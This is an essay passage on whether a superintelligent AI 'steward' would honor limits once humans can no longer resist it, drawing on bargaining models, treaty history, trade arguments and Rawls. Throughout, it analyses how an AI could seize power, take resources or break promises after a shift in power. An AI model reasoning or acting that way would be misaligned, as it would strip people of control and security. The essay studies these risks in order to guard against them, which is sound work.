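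Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of this work. Politicians might increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Citizens might also need help from AI to understand the rules they live under. Rulers and citizens would then both depend on these systems.

Better information could also make coordination harder for the ruled. Boix writes in *AI and democracy* that AI seems to strengthen states' ability to monitor and repress. In Fearon's model, citizens who see only their own treatment cannot unite against a ruler who robs them one at a time. A steward that read everyone's messages would know which citizens were angry before those citizens knew about each other.

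People would still know some things better than a steward, such as what they want and how its decisions affect them. A steward trying to serve them would therefore have a reason to listen, and perhaps to let them speak freely. But a steward that didn't care what they wanted would have no use for the information, so people could not protect themselves by withholding it. The historical evidence that ignorance restrained rulers is also weaker than the evidence that their need for taxes and soldiers did.

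### The force of numbers

Subjects can revolt as a last resort, but how much their numbers count has depended on weapons. A 2024 study by McInnes and colleagues, which Drago and Laine discuss, compares bronze weapons with iron ones. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of warriors in chariots could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Once people learned to work iron, rulers could arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power became less concentrated, and economic inequality fell.

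Drago and Laine think that AI could shift power back to a few people. They expect states to detect nearly every serious threat early, and cheap autonomous drones might defeat any armed uprising that still broke out. So they doubt that future autocrats would build welfare states out of fear, as Oman's ruler did. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government.

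A large population could still have some leverage against a steward that nobody could overthrow. The steward's computers would need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and many people live near power lines that they could sabotage. In Grossman's terms, sabotage would raise the cost of conflict even if it left the people's odds of winning near zero. The size of that increase would depend on how well the steward guarded its equipment, how quickly it could repair the damage and how many copies of itself it kept elsewhere.

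### Human rulers with AI, and AI as the ruler

Much of this literature concerns people who use AI to rule other people. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Such a group would no longer need thousands of soldiers and officials, but it would need AI systems that obeyed it and whoever built and maintained them. Its members would also grow old and might fall out with one another.

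A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out another weakness. Someone who used AI to stage a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power, and could not easily use other people to control it at the same time. A ruler who had got rid of the human soldiers would be guarded only by machines. The coup would therefore make it much easier for an AI system with goals of its own to keep the power for itself.

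Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in which nobody seizes power. Companies replace workers to keep up with competitors, and states automate their armies and offices to keep up with other states. Each step makes sense to those who take it, but together the steps leave people with little influence over these institutions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That is a substantial assumption, because people still have some influence at the start and could use it to slow the process.

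When the AI is itself the ruler, premise 4 becomes easier to defend, because a steward whose machines were all copies or instruments of itself would not have to worry that they were loyal to someone else. But Anthropic's remedy stops working, because it requires the system that refuses an order to be separate from the ruler who gives it. If they are the same system, a refusal is only the ruler deciding not to do something, and people would be relying on its motives. Independent AI systems could restore that separation, provided the steward could not do without them.

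### The argument from trade

One might still expect a steward to leave people alone because it gains from trading with them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in detail that trade can keep humans and AI systems at peace. They consider AI systems that are at least as capable as people and have different goals from ours, and they propose giving these systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue.

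They begin with a game in which humans and an AI system can each attack or ignore the other. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. A contract not to attack would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

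Courts can enforce small contracts, however. An AI system might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Suppose each such exchange gives both sides a payoff of 3. An attack can happen only once, since it ends all future dealings, but exchanges can continue indefinitely. After 1,667 of them, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Each side then has a selfish reason to keep the peace, and that reason is stronger the longer it expects trade to continue.

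Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade has this effect among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies also find that countries that trade more fight less, although some find the opposite.

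The model leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would only mean that more exchanges were needed, but that isn't always true. At a discount factor of 0.99 per exchange, even endless trade is worth only 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300 today, far less than 5,000. But exchanges can be frequent. If the discount factor is 0.9 per year, about 176 exchanges a year, or one every two days, are enough. Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of agreements, so impatience is not a serious problem for their argument.

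Peace is also only one of the equilibria in their game. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade. If future trade is worth 10,000 to each side, trading is the better choice when the chance that the other side will also trade is above one in six. If future trade is worth only slightly more than 5,000, each side has to be nearly certain that the other will trade. Larger gains from trade therefore make peace more robust, so the argument depends on how large those gains would be.

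### What people could sell to a superintelligence

Salib and Goldstein use the economic principle of comparative advantage to argue that a steward and people could both gain from trade even if the steward were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a steward's machine could either solve 100 engineering problems or inspect 10 bridges, while a person could inspect 1 bridge or solve a tenth of a problem. For each bridge the machine inspects, it solves 10 fewer problems. If the steward instead pays a person the value of 1 solved problem to inspect the bridge, it gains the value of 9 solved problems, and the person earns ten times what an hour of engineering would have brought in. Salib and Goldstein think such bargains could last much longer than many people expect.

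Comparative advantage guarantees that some exchange would benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that a person could live on. The steward would pay well for bridge inspections only while its machines were scarce. If it could build and run more machines that inspected a bridge for the equivalent of 0.01 solved problems, it would never pay a person more than that for an inspection. Someone whose food, housing and energy cost the equivalent of 0.5 solved problems an hour could not live on that wage, even though working would still be better than not working.

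People might get little warning of this from their wages. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh of how AI that can do any human job would affect wages. In their model, people always have enough work if automation is slow enough. Kulveit and colleagues present a version of this kind of model in which automation reaches every task within a fixed time, and wages rise at first but collapse before the last tasks are automated. People could be growing richer when a ruler was about to stop needing their work.

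Seizure is a more serious threat than low wages. A person who sells the steward 0.01 worth of work an hour also occupies land and uses energy. If the steward could get 0.5 an hour from that land and energy, it would gain fifty times as much by taking them as by trading with their owner. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competition over land, energy and raw materials, and it could price people out of necessities even without seizure.

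Salib and Goldstein's model understates this temptation because it counts the gains from an attack once, as 5,000, while trade creates new value worth 3 in every round. A steward could also use the resources it seized to produce more. If they produced nothing further, trade would need 1,667 rounds to catch up with an attack. If they produced an extra 1 per round, it would need 2,500, and if they produced 4, it would never catch up.

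A steward's position would also differ from that of the AI systems in Salib and Goldstein's game. In the game, a war leaves each side with a payoff of 1,000, but a steward that could win easily might keep nearly everything. Salib and Goldstein's small contracts depend on courts that can enforce them against either side, and a steward that governed would control the courts, the police or both. They acknowledge that no contract can stop a party from capturing the institutions that enforce contracts.

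They also concede that trade would stop protecting people who had nothing left to offer. Property would help for a while, because a steward might prefer buying land or computers to fighting a war that destroyed them. But once people had sold what it wanted, only the value of their work would give it a reason to keep the peace. Trade therefore gives an AI system much more reason for restraint if it still needs people's computers and labor.

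### What AI still needs at the end of 2026

Premise 4 is not true of any AI system that exists in 2026. Salib and Goldstein note that humans currently own all the computers that AI systems run on. Companies legally own the AI systems and can switch them off, retrain them or cut their computing power. An AI system that wants more computing power has to get it from people, by bargaining, persuasion or theft.

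Governments also still need the people who make AI, as a dispute between Anthropic and the United States Department of Defense showed. In February 2026, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri 2026), the department demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the department labeled the company a supply chain risk, a designation previously used only against foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

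Anthropic was acting here as one of the "many hands", but the constitution it wrote for Claude played no part. That document covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has confirmed that models for the military would not necessarily be trained on it. The limits on military use came from a contract that the company's leaders were willing to defend. Abiri objects that such a decision should not depend on one chief executive's moral strength, and argues that only public institutions can constrain how a state uses AI.

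The dispute also showed how quickly a government can come to need the AI. According to press reports that Abiri cites, American forces kept using Claude during the strikes on Iran in March 2026, after the government had declared it a risk and banned it, because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove. The government needed it even though it did only a small part of the work of running an army, helping to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles.

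Depending on AI in this way gives people less control over it, even while it still needs them. A company or state that cannot do its work without an AI system will hesitate to switch it off, even if the law allows it. But people still mine the metals, build the chip factories and repair the power stations that every AI system depends on. A steward could do without them only when machines could build, power and repair other machines, starting from raw materials. Until then, its subjects could hurt it by refusing to work.

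## Promises made before the balance of power shifts

While AI systems still depend on people's work, people could insist on terms before agreeing to a steward, such as regular elections, secure property and a right to shut it down. But the steward would be much stronger by the time it had to honor those terms. Political scientists who study war have worked out when such bargains fail.

### Why a good offer now may not be enough

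War destroys things that both sides want, so two sides that agree about who would win should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. One reason they sometimes can't, according to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that one side may be about to become stronger and cannot credibly promise not to exploit its new strength. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that the same problem underlies several other kinds of conflict, including disputes over land that would give its new owner a military advantage.

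Suppose people and a steward must divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. People would win a contest with probability 0.7 in the first period, but only 0.05 in the second. The winner takes everything from then on, and a contest reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

If people force a contest now, they can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If they wait, the steward can give them at most the whole of the first period, worth 1. In the second period, the steward could expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 from a contest, so it would leave people at most 0.15. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.15 to them, and the steward can't make up the difference because it has nothing more to offer in the first period.

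| | People | Steward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest now | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Best credible offer if people wait | 1.15 | 0.85 | 2 |
| A division that both prefer to a contest now | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2 |

The deal in the last row would leave both sides better off than a contest now. But people would need 0.4 of the second period to reach a total of 1.4, and by then the steward could get more by fighting than by keeping the deal.

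Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than peace would save. In the example, the steward can secure 0.5 by fighting now and 0.85 by fighting later, a gain of 0.35, while peace saves only 0.2. If people's later odds were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the steward could credibly leave them 0.3 of the second period, just enough to make waiting worthwhile.

This can happen even when both sides understand each other's motives. Fearon stresses that the declining side may fight even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, in large part because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to make a credible promise not to do so may have contributed to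 a war both countries wanted to avoid.

### What it means to settle the matter now

Before a steward held power, people could settle the matter by refusing to hand power over, without attacking anyone. In the example, 0.7 would then be the chance that their refusal succeeds, which is below 1 because another company or country might install a steward anyway. The 0.1 would be what they spend on enforcing the refusal.

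The example leaves out the best reason for handing over power, which is that a steward might make the future much richer. If the second period were worth 4 under a steward but only 1 without one, the steward could credibly leave people 0.05 × 4 + 0.1 = 0.3, and waiting would be as good as refusing. Over a very long future, the gain would have to make up for the whole fall in people's odds. A fall from 0.7 to 0.05 would require a future about 14 times as valuable, and a fall to 0.001 would require one about 700 times as valuable. Some supporters might expect gains that large. But these figures assume people get the most the steward could credibly offer, and it might give them much less.

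People might also hand power over so gradually that they never reach a step worth refusing. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which one country demands territory from another, and each piece of land makes the first country a little stronger. If every piece changes the odds only slightly, the two never fight. The stronger country keeps demanding as much as the weaker one will give up without a war, and the weaker one may lose a great deal. Companies and governments that hand their work to AI one task at a time could lose power in the same way. A slow shift makes a contest less likely, but it doesn't make the stronger side's promises more reliable.

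Humanity is also not a single party. Powell shows that a government may choose a war that is bad for its country if victory would help it stay in office, because its rivals at home cannot credibly promise to share power after they replace it. For the same reason, a government that expects to lose office might install a steward on terms that are bad for most of its citizens.

### Bargaining with an AI system that is still improving

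In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies these models to AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He expects their power to shift quickly because developers can improve AI systems fairly predictably by adding data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly as the systems grow, and AI systems may increasingly improve themselves. He considers sudden jumps the most dangerous because gradual shifts leave more room for bargaining.

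Goldstein also thinks that humans and AI systems would often disagree about who would win. Suppose people think they have a 70 percent chance and the AI system thinks it has a 60 percent chance. If they fought over something worth 1 and each side would lose 0.1 in the fighting whoever won, people would want at least 0.6 to keep the peace and the AI system would want at least 0.5. These demands add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both. People have little experience to correct such mistakes, since there has never been a war between humans and AI.

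Some of the terms people would most want would themselves shift power. A working off-switch weakens an AI system, while permission to improve itself strengthens it. Goldstein argues that compromise on such terms is unusually difficult because even a limited right to self-improvement shifts some power to the system.

Fearon points out that a rising state may prefer to give up some of its new strength if this keeps others from attacking it. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, and sometimes did. Goldstein's proposal to cap improvements in AI capabilities would similarly prevent part of the shift in power. In the two-period example, a cap that kept people's later odds at 0.2 or better would be enough.

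Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems of roughly human-level power. He compares dealings with much stronger systems to humans stepping on anthills, where the stronger side has almost nothing to lose. His models therefore fit the period when people might negotiate with a future steward better than the later period when the steward would have to keep the bargain.

### The vote as a lasting transfer of power

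A side that expects to grow weaker could ask for an institution that will give it power later, instead of a payment now. In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on the origins of dictatorship and democracy, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) explain the spread of voting rights this way. Citizens under a dictatorship have few legal powers, but they can threaten a revolution when they are organized and the government cannot suppress them with its army. This combination is rare and seldom lasts, so citizens who can make the threat have reason to expect that they will soon be weak again.

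Suppose a country produces 100 a year for two years. A revolution would destroy 40 percent of each year's output and give citizens the other 60, or 120 over the two years. The elite could offer citizens the whole 100 this year to go home. But once the crowds had gone, the elite would have no reason to give them anything next year, so citizens would do better to revolt. If the elite instead gives them the vote and they use it to obtain 70 a year, they can expect 140. They accept, and the elite keeps 30 a year, whereas a revolution would have left it with nothing.

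In 1831, Earl Grey, the British prime minister, gave a similar reason for extending the vote. He opposed universal suffrage, but told Parliament that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson find that similar threats led Sweden, Argentina and several other countries to extend voting rights.

Like these citizens, people bargaining over a steward would be strong now and expect to be weak later. A constitution that gave them votes, courts and vetoes might seem better than any payment the steward could make in advance.

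Levinson doubts that the theory explains why the elite doesn't take the vote back. He asks how citizens who lack the lasting power to secure a yearly payment will have enough power to defend democracy. In the example, the second 70 depends on the elite holding next year's election, just as a promised payment would depend on the elite paying it.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that overthrowing a democracy is hard. Parties and trade unions grow up around elections and defend them, and the majority may gain more control over the army. Control over the army is a strong safeguard because it changes who would win a fight. But a steward that ran its own machines could give its subjects every vote they asked for without giving them control over any armed force.

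Institutions built to preserve a group's influence don't always survive its loss of power. In 1801 the Federalist Party, which had just lost the American presidency and Congress, tried to hold on to the courts. Levinson describes how Thomas Jefferson's Republicans repealed the law that had reorganized the courts, began impeaching Federalist judges and intimidated the Supreme Court into avoiding conflict with them.

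### Why an institution might outlive the power that made it

Levinson still thinks institutions can become hard to remove, and one of his reasons is that they help people coordinate. People who disagree about many things may all benefit from an agreed way to settle their disputes, and replacing it would mean fighting over what comes next. He gives the example of a divided university faculty that accepts the choices of its appointments committee, including some that most members dislike, because otherwise the members would argue over every appointment.

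A steward would have this reason for restraint only if it needed other parties' agreement. A single system, or many copies with the same goals, might settle its internal disagreements without a constitution. Its subjects would still benefit from coordinating with each other, but if it takes twelve citizens to remove a ruler, nine cannot do it however well they coordinate.

People also make investments that depend on the existing rules. Political parties organize themselves around the electoral system, and advocacy groups hire lawyers who know how to win in the courts. These investments would lose much of their value if the rules changed, and the potential loss usually grows the longer the rules last.

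A steward might have such investments too, especially early on, if it had built its business and its machines to work under human laws. In the two-period example, people would find waiting worthwhile only if the steward lost a further 0.15 by abandoning the rules. It would then expect only 0.7 from a contest in the second period and could credibly promise people 0.3. But a steward that could quickly write new laws and train machines to administer them might lose very little by starting again.

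Levinson's third reason is political feedback, in which an arrangement strengthens the people who support it. The American tax deduction for mortgage interest has created a large group of homeowners who defend it. On one account of European history, limits on monarchs let merchants grow rich from Atlantic trade, and they used their wealth to demand stronger property rights. Voters rarely vote to disenfranchise themselves. But Levinson points out that this reluctance protects the right to vote only within a democracy, and doesn't protect the democracy from someone who can overthrow it.

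Feedback could work against people living under a steward, because every job they gave it would increase its influence while the officials who used to do that job lost practice. A ruler may also be able to change who the voters are. Levinson cites an account in which James Michael Curley, a mayor of Boston, and Robert Mugabe, the ruler of Zimbabwe, used hostile speeches and harsh redistribution to drive their opponents away, leaving an electorate that favored them.

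Levinson also explains why institutions may last longer than particular policies. People usually can't predict whom an institution will favor in the long run, and a group that loses one decision can hope to win others that matter more to it. A steward might be much better at predicting the decisions, and it might not have to accept all of them. Suppose two of a court's rulings benefit the steward by 5 and 3, and a third leaves it worse off by 2. If the steward must accept or reject the court as a whole, it will accept it and gain 6. If it could ignore the third ruling without consequences, it would gain 8.

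Investments seem the most likely of these reasons to restrain a steward, though perhaps only while rebuilding institutions still took it substantial resources. Coordination and feedback would help more if several AI systems with different goals needed a constitution to manage disputes among themselves.

### Treaties with a growing power

The United States and American Indian nations signed about 600 treaties and agreements between 1784 and 1911, as US power grew enormously. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling, 2014) uses a computer to compare the language of these documents and rank them by how harsh their terms were for the tribes.

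Spirling asked whether treaty terms changed after 1871, when the president lost the right to negotiate treaties with the tribes and the House of Representatives gained more say over agreements with them. He found little sign that they did. The terms had already become harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes grew weaker. He concluded that particular institutions make little difference to a weaker party that faces overwhelming economic and military power.

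His study measures the terms of new agreements. It is good evidence that bargains reflect the balance of power at signing, but it doesn't directly show what happens to a promise when the balance changes afterward, because a country can demand harsher terms in new treaties while still honoring its old ones.

The United States sometimes could not keep its promises even when its leaders tried. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how, in the 1780s, General Josiah Harmar evicted settlers from land that treaties guaranteed to the tribes, but more settlers kept arriving. By 1786 the Cherokee, the Shawnee and many other nations had formed an alliance in response. A company that negotiated on behalf of its AI system might have a similar problem, because it might be unable to control later versions of the system or systems built by rivals.

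When Congress ended treaty-making with Native nations in 1871, it agreed to honor the treaties already in force. American Indian magazine's *1871* puts the number at about 368. One was the Treaty of Fort Laramie, which the United States made with the Lakota Sioux and their allies in 1868, after a war over a trail through their hunting grounds. The government agreed to abandon its forts along the trail and set aside a large reservation that included the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota. The treaty also required three-quarters of the adult men to sign before the Sioux could give up any of this land.

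In 1874 an army expedition reported gold in the Black Hills, and miners rushed in. Two years later Congress refused to pay for any more food for the Sioux unless they gave up the hills. By then many Sioux could no longer live by hunting and depended on government rations. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed the agreement that followed, but Congress took the land anyway in 1877.

The three-quarters rule gave the weaker side, the Sioux, a veto over changes to the bargain, and people might want a similar safeguard in a steward's constitution. The rule failed within nine years because the Sioux, who had made war expensive for the United States in 1868, needed its food by 1876. People who came to rely on a steward for food, electricity and medicine could be in the same position, and the steward might then break its promises without using force.

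The treaty still had some legal value a century later. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the Sioux compensation, which came to more than $100 million with interest. The Sioux refused the money and asked for the land. A written promise can therefore help the weaker side long after that side has lost the power to enforce it, but this one did so only because the stronger side let its own courts judge the case and accepted the result.

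In Grossman's account, American slaveholders distrusted offers of compensation because of what had happened to planters in the West Indies. They expected any assurance to lose its value once they could no longer defend it, and they seceded while they were still strong. They also had other reasons to refuse, since slavery was making them rich, so the case is weak evidence that distrust alone prevented a bargain.

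The history of the vote in Britain is more encouraging, since elites never took it back from the workers who had won it. But those workers could still strike, riot and refuse to fight in wars, so they never had to defend the vote without other kinds of power.

### Using AI to make institutions last

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions or even trillions of years. They use AGI to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Such an institution might enforce a ban on certain weapons, or ensure that people always make the major decisions democratically.

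Human institutions drift from their purposes partly because officials misremember what the founders wanted, care about their own survival and status, and eventually die and are replaced. An AI-run institution could store its goals in many places and use digital error correction to keep the copies exact. It could also preserve whole AI minds from its early years and ask them how the original goals apply to new situations.

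Preserving the goals doesn't guarantee that the AI systems will keep following them, because systems that learn from experience might develop different goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest restoring systems to an earlier, well-tested state, having AI systems monitor each other, and letting many copies vote on difficult decisions. If each copy independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a majority vote among five copies will be wrong about 0.9 percent of the time, and among eleven about 0.03 percent. But voting would not help if all the copies shared a flaw.

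People could use their present power to create an institution that is strong enough to defend itself and has no wish to change its purpose. This is one answer to Levinson's question about why an institution would outlast the power that made it. "AGI and Lock-in" argues that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. In the two-period example, a steward built this way might leave people 0.4 of the second period even though it could get more by fighting.

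The argument depends on people first learning how to give AI systems the goals they intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. They think AI systems with the wrong goals could end up ruling the world if people kept building more powerful AI without solving this problem. They claim only that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone is likely to build them.

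People would also need to check that a particular steward had the right goals before they gave it power. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes AI agents that limit what their own programs can do and let the other side verify those limits. Two AI systems of similar ability might be able to inspect each other this way. People would find it harder to inspect a system much more capable than they are, and they would also need to know that it could not remove the limits later.

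Even a steward that followed its original instructions perfectly could cause harm if the instructions were bad. The American constitution originally protected slavery, and later generations could remove that protection only because the constitution could be changed. People could instruct a steward to accept changes that its subjects agreed on, but it would then have to judge whether they had really agreed and whether anyone had manipulated them.

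## Whether good motives can do the work of counter-power

A steward that no longer needed its subjects' work and had no reason to fear them might still keep every promise to them because it wanted to. Premise 2 of the argument leaves out this possibility. The premise is that limits on a sovereign last only if the sovereign would lose more than it gained by breaking them, which assumes that it would gain something.

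### A ruler with nothing to deter

People need a deterrent only against someone who would otherwise do what they fear. A steward might not want to do it because it has little at stake in the matter, in which case the weaker side can end up with everything under Grossman's formula. Or the steward might care about its subjects, or about the limits themselves, so that a breach would be a loss to it even if nobody resisted.

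Fearon's game shows how much this second kind of restraint could achieve. A ruler who cares only about what he keeps takes all 100 units every year if there are nine citizens and removing him requires twelve protesters. Suppose instead that he also cares about the citizens, and that an extra unit matters less to whoever already has a lot. If he values his own share at its logarithm and the citizens' share at *w* times its logarithm, he does best by giving them *w*/(1 + *w*) of the total. They get 90 if *w* is 9, 50 if *w* is 1, and about 9 if *w* is 0.1. Ninety is the most they could have obtained from a selfish ruler whom five of them could remove.

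So premise 2 is false as a general rule, because a ruler who cares enough needs no deterrent. The argument holds only if people have reason to doubt that a steward would have such motives or keep them.

### Peace from prudence and peace from conviction

The philosopher John Rawls separated these two kinds of restraint. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he uses "modus vivendi" for a peace that each side keeps only because the present balance of forces makes it prudent. His example is a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Sensible negotiators make sure that neither state would gain by violating it, but both remain ready to pursue their goals at the other's expense if conditions change. The self-enforcing constitutions in Grossman's and Przeworski's models are all a modus vivendi in this sense.

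In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies support the same basic rules, each for their own moral reasons. One person may support freedom of worship because her faith teaches toleration, and another because he agrees with Kant or Mill about how people should live. A third may have no wider theory but think that political values such as liberty normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

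Rawls's test for such a consensus is whether a group would keep respecting the rules after it became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed it, because both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Either group would have ended toleration once it was strong enough.

A steward would face an extreme form of this test, since it might be permanently dominant. If it supported its constitution as Rawls's citizens support theirs, its growing strength would not matter.

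But Rawls was describing a consensus among many groups. People who would abolish toleration do little harm while they remain a small minority, because everyone else can expect power to stay with groups that value the rules. Under a steward, toleration would depend on the convictions of a single party. Rawls was also pessimistic about government on that scale, accepting Kant's view that a world state would be either an oppressive autocracy or continually disturbed by civil wars.

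A steward could also be kind without valuing the limits. Rawls doubted whether utilitarians, who judge policies by the total or average welfare they produce, could belong to an overlapping consensus, because suppressing some people's liberties might be the best way to raise the total. Suppose a steward could make each of a million people better off by 1 unit of welfare by silencing a thousand others, who would lose 500 units each. The gains would total 1,000,000 and the losses 500,000, so a utilitarian steward would silence the thousand out of concern for everyone, including them.

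Rawls hoped that utilitarians could support basic liberties indirectly, as a means to the greatest welfare in the long run. This gives human officials a good reason to respect those liberties, because officials often misjudge particular cases or favor themselves. It would be a weaker reason for a steward that trusted its own predictions, because it would respect the liberties only until it expected better results from violating them. A steward without counter-power over it would therefore need to be benevolent and also care about staying within its limits, even when it expected some good to come from crossing them.

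### Whether self-interest is as fragile as Rawls thought

A defender of self-interest can answer Rawls with Weingast's and Przeworski's models. In those models, a party that wins an election gains power but still has reason to obey the rules. Power can therefore change hands many times without ending the peace, and selfish citizens behave much as conscientious ones would.

On this view, Rawls's comparison with a treaty is misleading. A state's power can grow for reasons unrelated to the treaties it has signed, whereas a government's power comes from the constitution, and citizens took the prospect of losing elections into account when they accepted it.

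This is a good defense of ordinary democracy, but it gives little support to a constitution that binds a steward. The steward's power would come from its machines and abilities, whatever the constitution provided, so the comparison with a treaty would be accurate in its case. The models also assume that no one acting alone can overturn the constitution, which a steward might be able to do.

### Officials who feel bound

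Moral restraint of this kind may already help sustain human constitutions. In *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, a response to Levinson, Chafetz argues that Levinson explains obedience through material interests and overlooks political morality. Chafetz draws on an Aristotelian view, which influenced the framers of the United States Constitution, that people are morally obliged to abide by the community's decision about the public good. Chafetz suggests that a sense of this obligation explains at least some of powerful groups' commitment to constitutional limits.

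This obligation would be more useful in a steward than general kindness, because a steward that felt bound in Chafetz's way would defer to the community's judgment even when it thought the community was wrong. The utilitarian steward instead acts on its own judgment of what is good for people.

Officials who felt bound by a constitution usually also feared voters, courts and rivals, so it is hard to say how much the feeling alone can restrain someone. Rulers who have escaped those fears are a better test, and formal rules barely restrained Svolik's established dictators, such as Stalin and Mao. But these dictators are a biased sample, because people with strong scruples seldom fight their way to absolute power. There are therefore few historical cases that show how such people would use it.

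Beren Millidge's *Do We Want Obedience Or Alignment* (2025), an essay on whether AI systems should simply obey people or have values of their own, starts from the same problem of selection. Millidge argues that society's ordinary controls on bad people work when a bad person is much weaker than everyone else combined, because behaving well is then in that person's interest. These controls very rarely work on someone whose power nobody can challenge.

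Millidge thinks the heads of companies or governments would probably command an obedient superintelligent AI, and expects the climb to such positions to favor ambition and a talent for hiding it. People also evolved to compete for status, so some feel they have won only if others visibly lose. Millidge would therefore rather give the AI good values, set out in a written constitution that the public could read and comment on. A large and varied group is unlikely to agree on a document that serves one person's whims.

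Millidge's reasoning supports premise 3, but Millidge still favors relying on motives. If someone is going to hold power that nobody can check, a system trained to have decent values may be safer than a person who fought for the position. This is the best argument for a well-meaning steward, but it only compares two kinds of unchecked power and gives no reason to prefer either to power that others can still check.

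The essay also assumes that developers can give an AI the values they choose. Millidge adds safeguards, such as having the AI let people veto its actions and allowing it to refuse instructions but not to set out to right wrongs unasked. These safeguards would also be among the AI's values. When Parliament refused William money, he could not get it whatever his values were, but a steward that stopped valuing the veto could ignore it.

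### How the powerless fare

Infants cannot strike, vote or fight, yet most adults treat them kindly. If the powerful regularly restrain themselves toward those who could never punish them, then limits on power can hold without counter-power, which also casts doubt on premise 3.

An infant's main protection is its parents' affection, which is only a motive. When affection fails, relatives, teachers, the police and the courts may step in. A violent father is weaker than the people who can take his child away. Counter-power includes the power of others who side with the weak, so this outside protection fits premise 3 well. It fails most easily inside the home, where other adults can't see. But those adults mostly act from conscience, since few of them gain anything by reporting a stranger, so infants still depend on people who are both kind and strong enough to stop abuse.

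Small minorities depend on allies in a similar way. The Fifteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution, adopted in 1870, forbids denying anyone the vote because of race. Black men in the South voted in large numbers while federal troops and officials enforced it. Federal enforcement faded after the compromise of 1877, and by the early twentieth century Southern states had shut out most black voters through poll taxes, literacy tests and violence, although the amendment's wording had not changed. Black Southerners regained the vote on a large scale only after 1965, when Congress gave federal officials strong powers to enforce the amendment. Their own protests did much to bring this about, but they also needed allies with more force than the state governments had.

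Animals are closer to the position of people under a steward, because no stronger party stands above humanity to take their side. Good motives alone have won them some protection. In 1822 the British Parliament made it a crime to treat cattle cruelly, though cattle had no way to force it to act. Many countries now have such laws, and people have set aside large areas of land for wild animals. But concern for animals has restrained people most where restraint required little sacrifice. People still kill tens of billions of farm animals every year, many of them after a life in close confinement, and laws against cruelty often exempt standard farming practices.

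The comparison with how humans treat animals may be too pessimistic, since nobody designed humans to care about animals, while a steward's developers would presumably try to make it care about people. Still, our treatment of animals shows that a dominant group can sincerely disapprove of cruelty and yet inflict a great deal of it.

### Hume's weaker creatures

In *Enquiries Concerning the Human Understanding and Concerning the Principles of Morals*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that the laws of humanity would bind us to give them "gentle usage", but that we would not, properly speaking, be under any restraint of justice toward them, and that they could own nothing we had to respect.

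Zagorac's *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* takes the passage to show that rough equality of power was one of Hume's conditions for justice. In Hume's theory, the rules of property are conventions that people keep because each of them is better off if everyone does. Creatures too weak to cause trouble have nothing to offer us in return if we keep the rules toward them. Baier's *Hume on Resentment* points out that Hume describes dealings that look social, with commands, obedience and possessions, but denies that they amount to society, because society presupposes a degree of equality.

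People living under a steward would be much like these creatures. They might live very well, since gentle treatment from something that powerful could include medicine, safety and wealth. But if Hume was right, they would have all of it only by the steward's permission. Hume saw how weak a protection gentle treatment could be, writing that Europeans, who thought themselves far superior to the Indians, had thrown off the restraints of justice toward them and even those of humanity.

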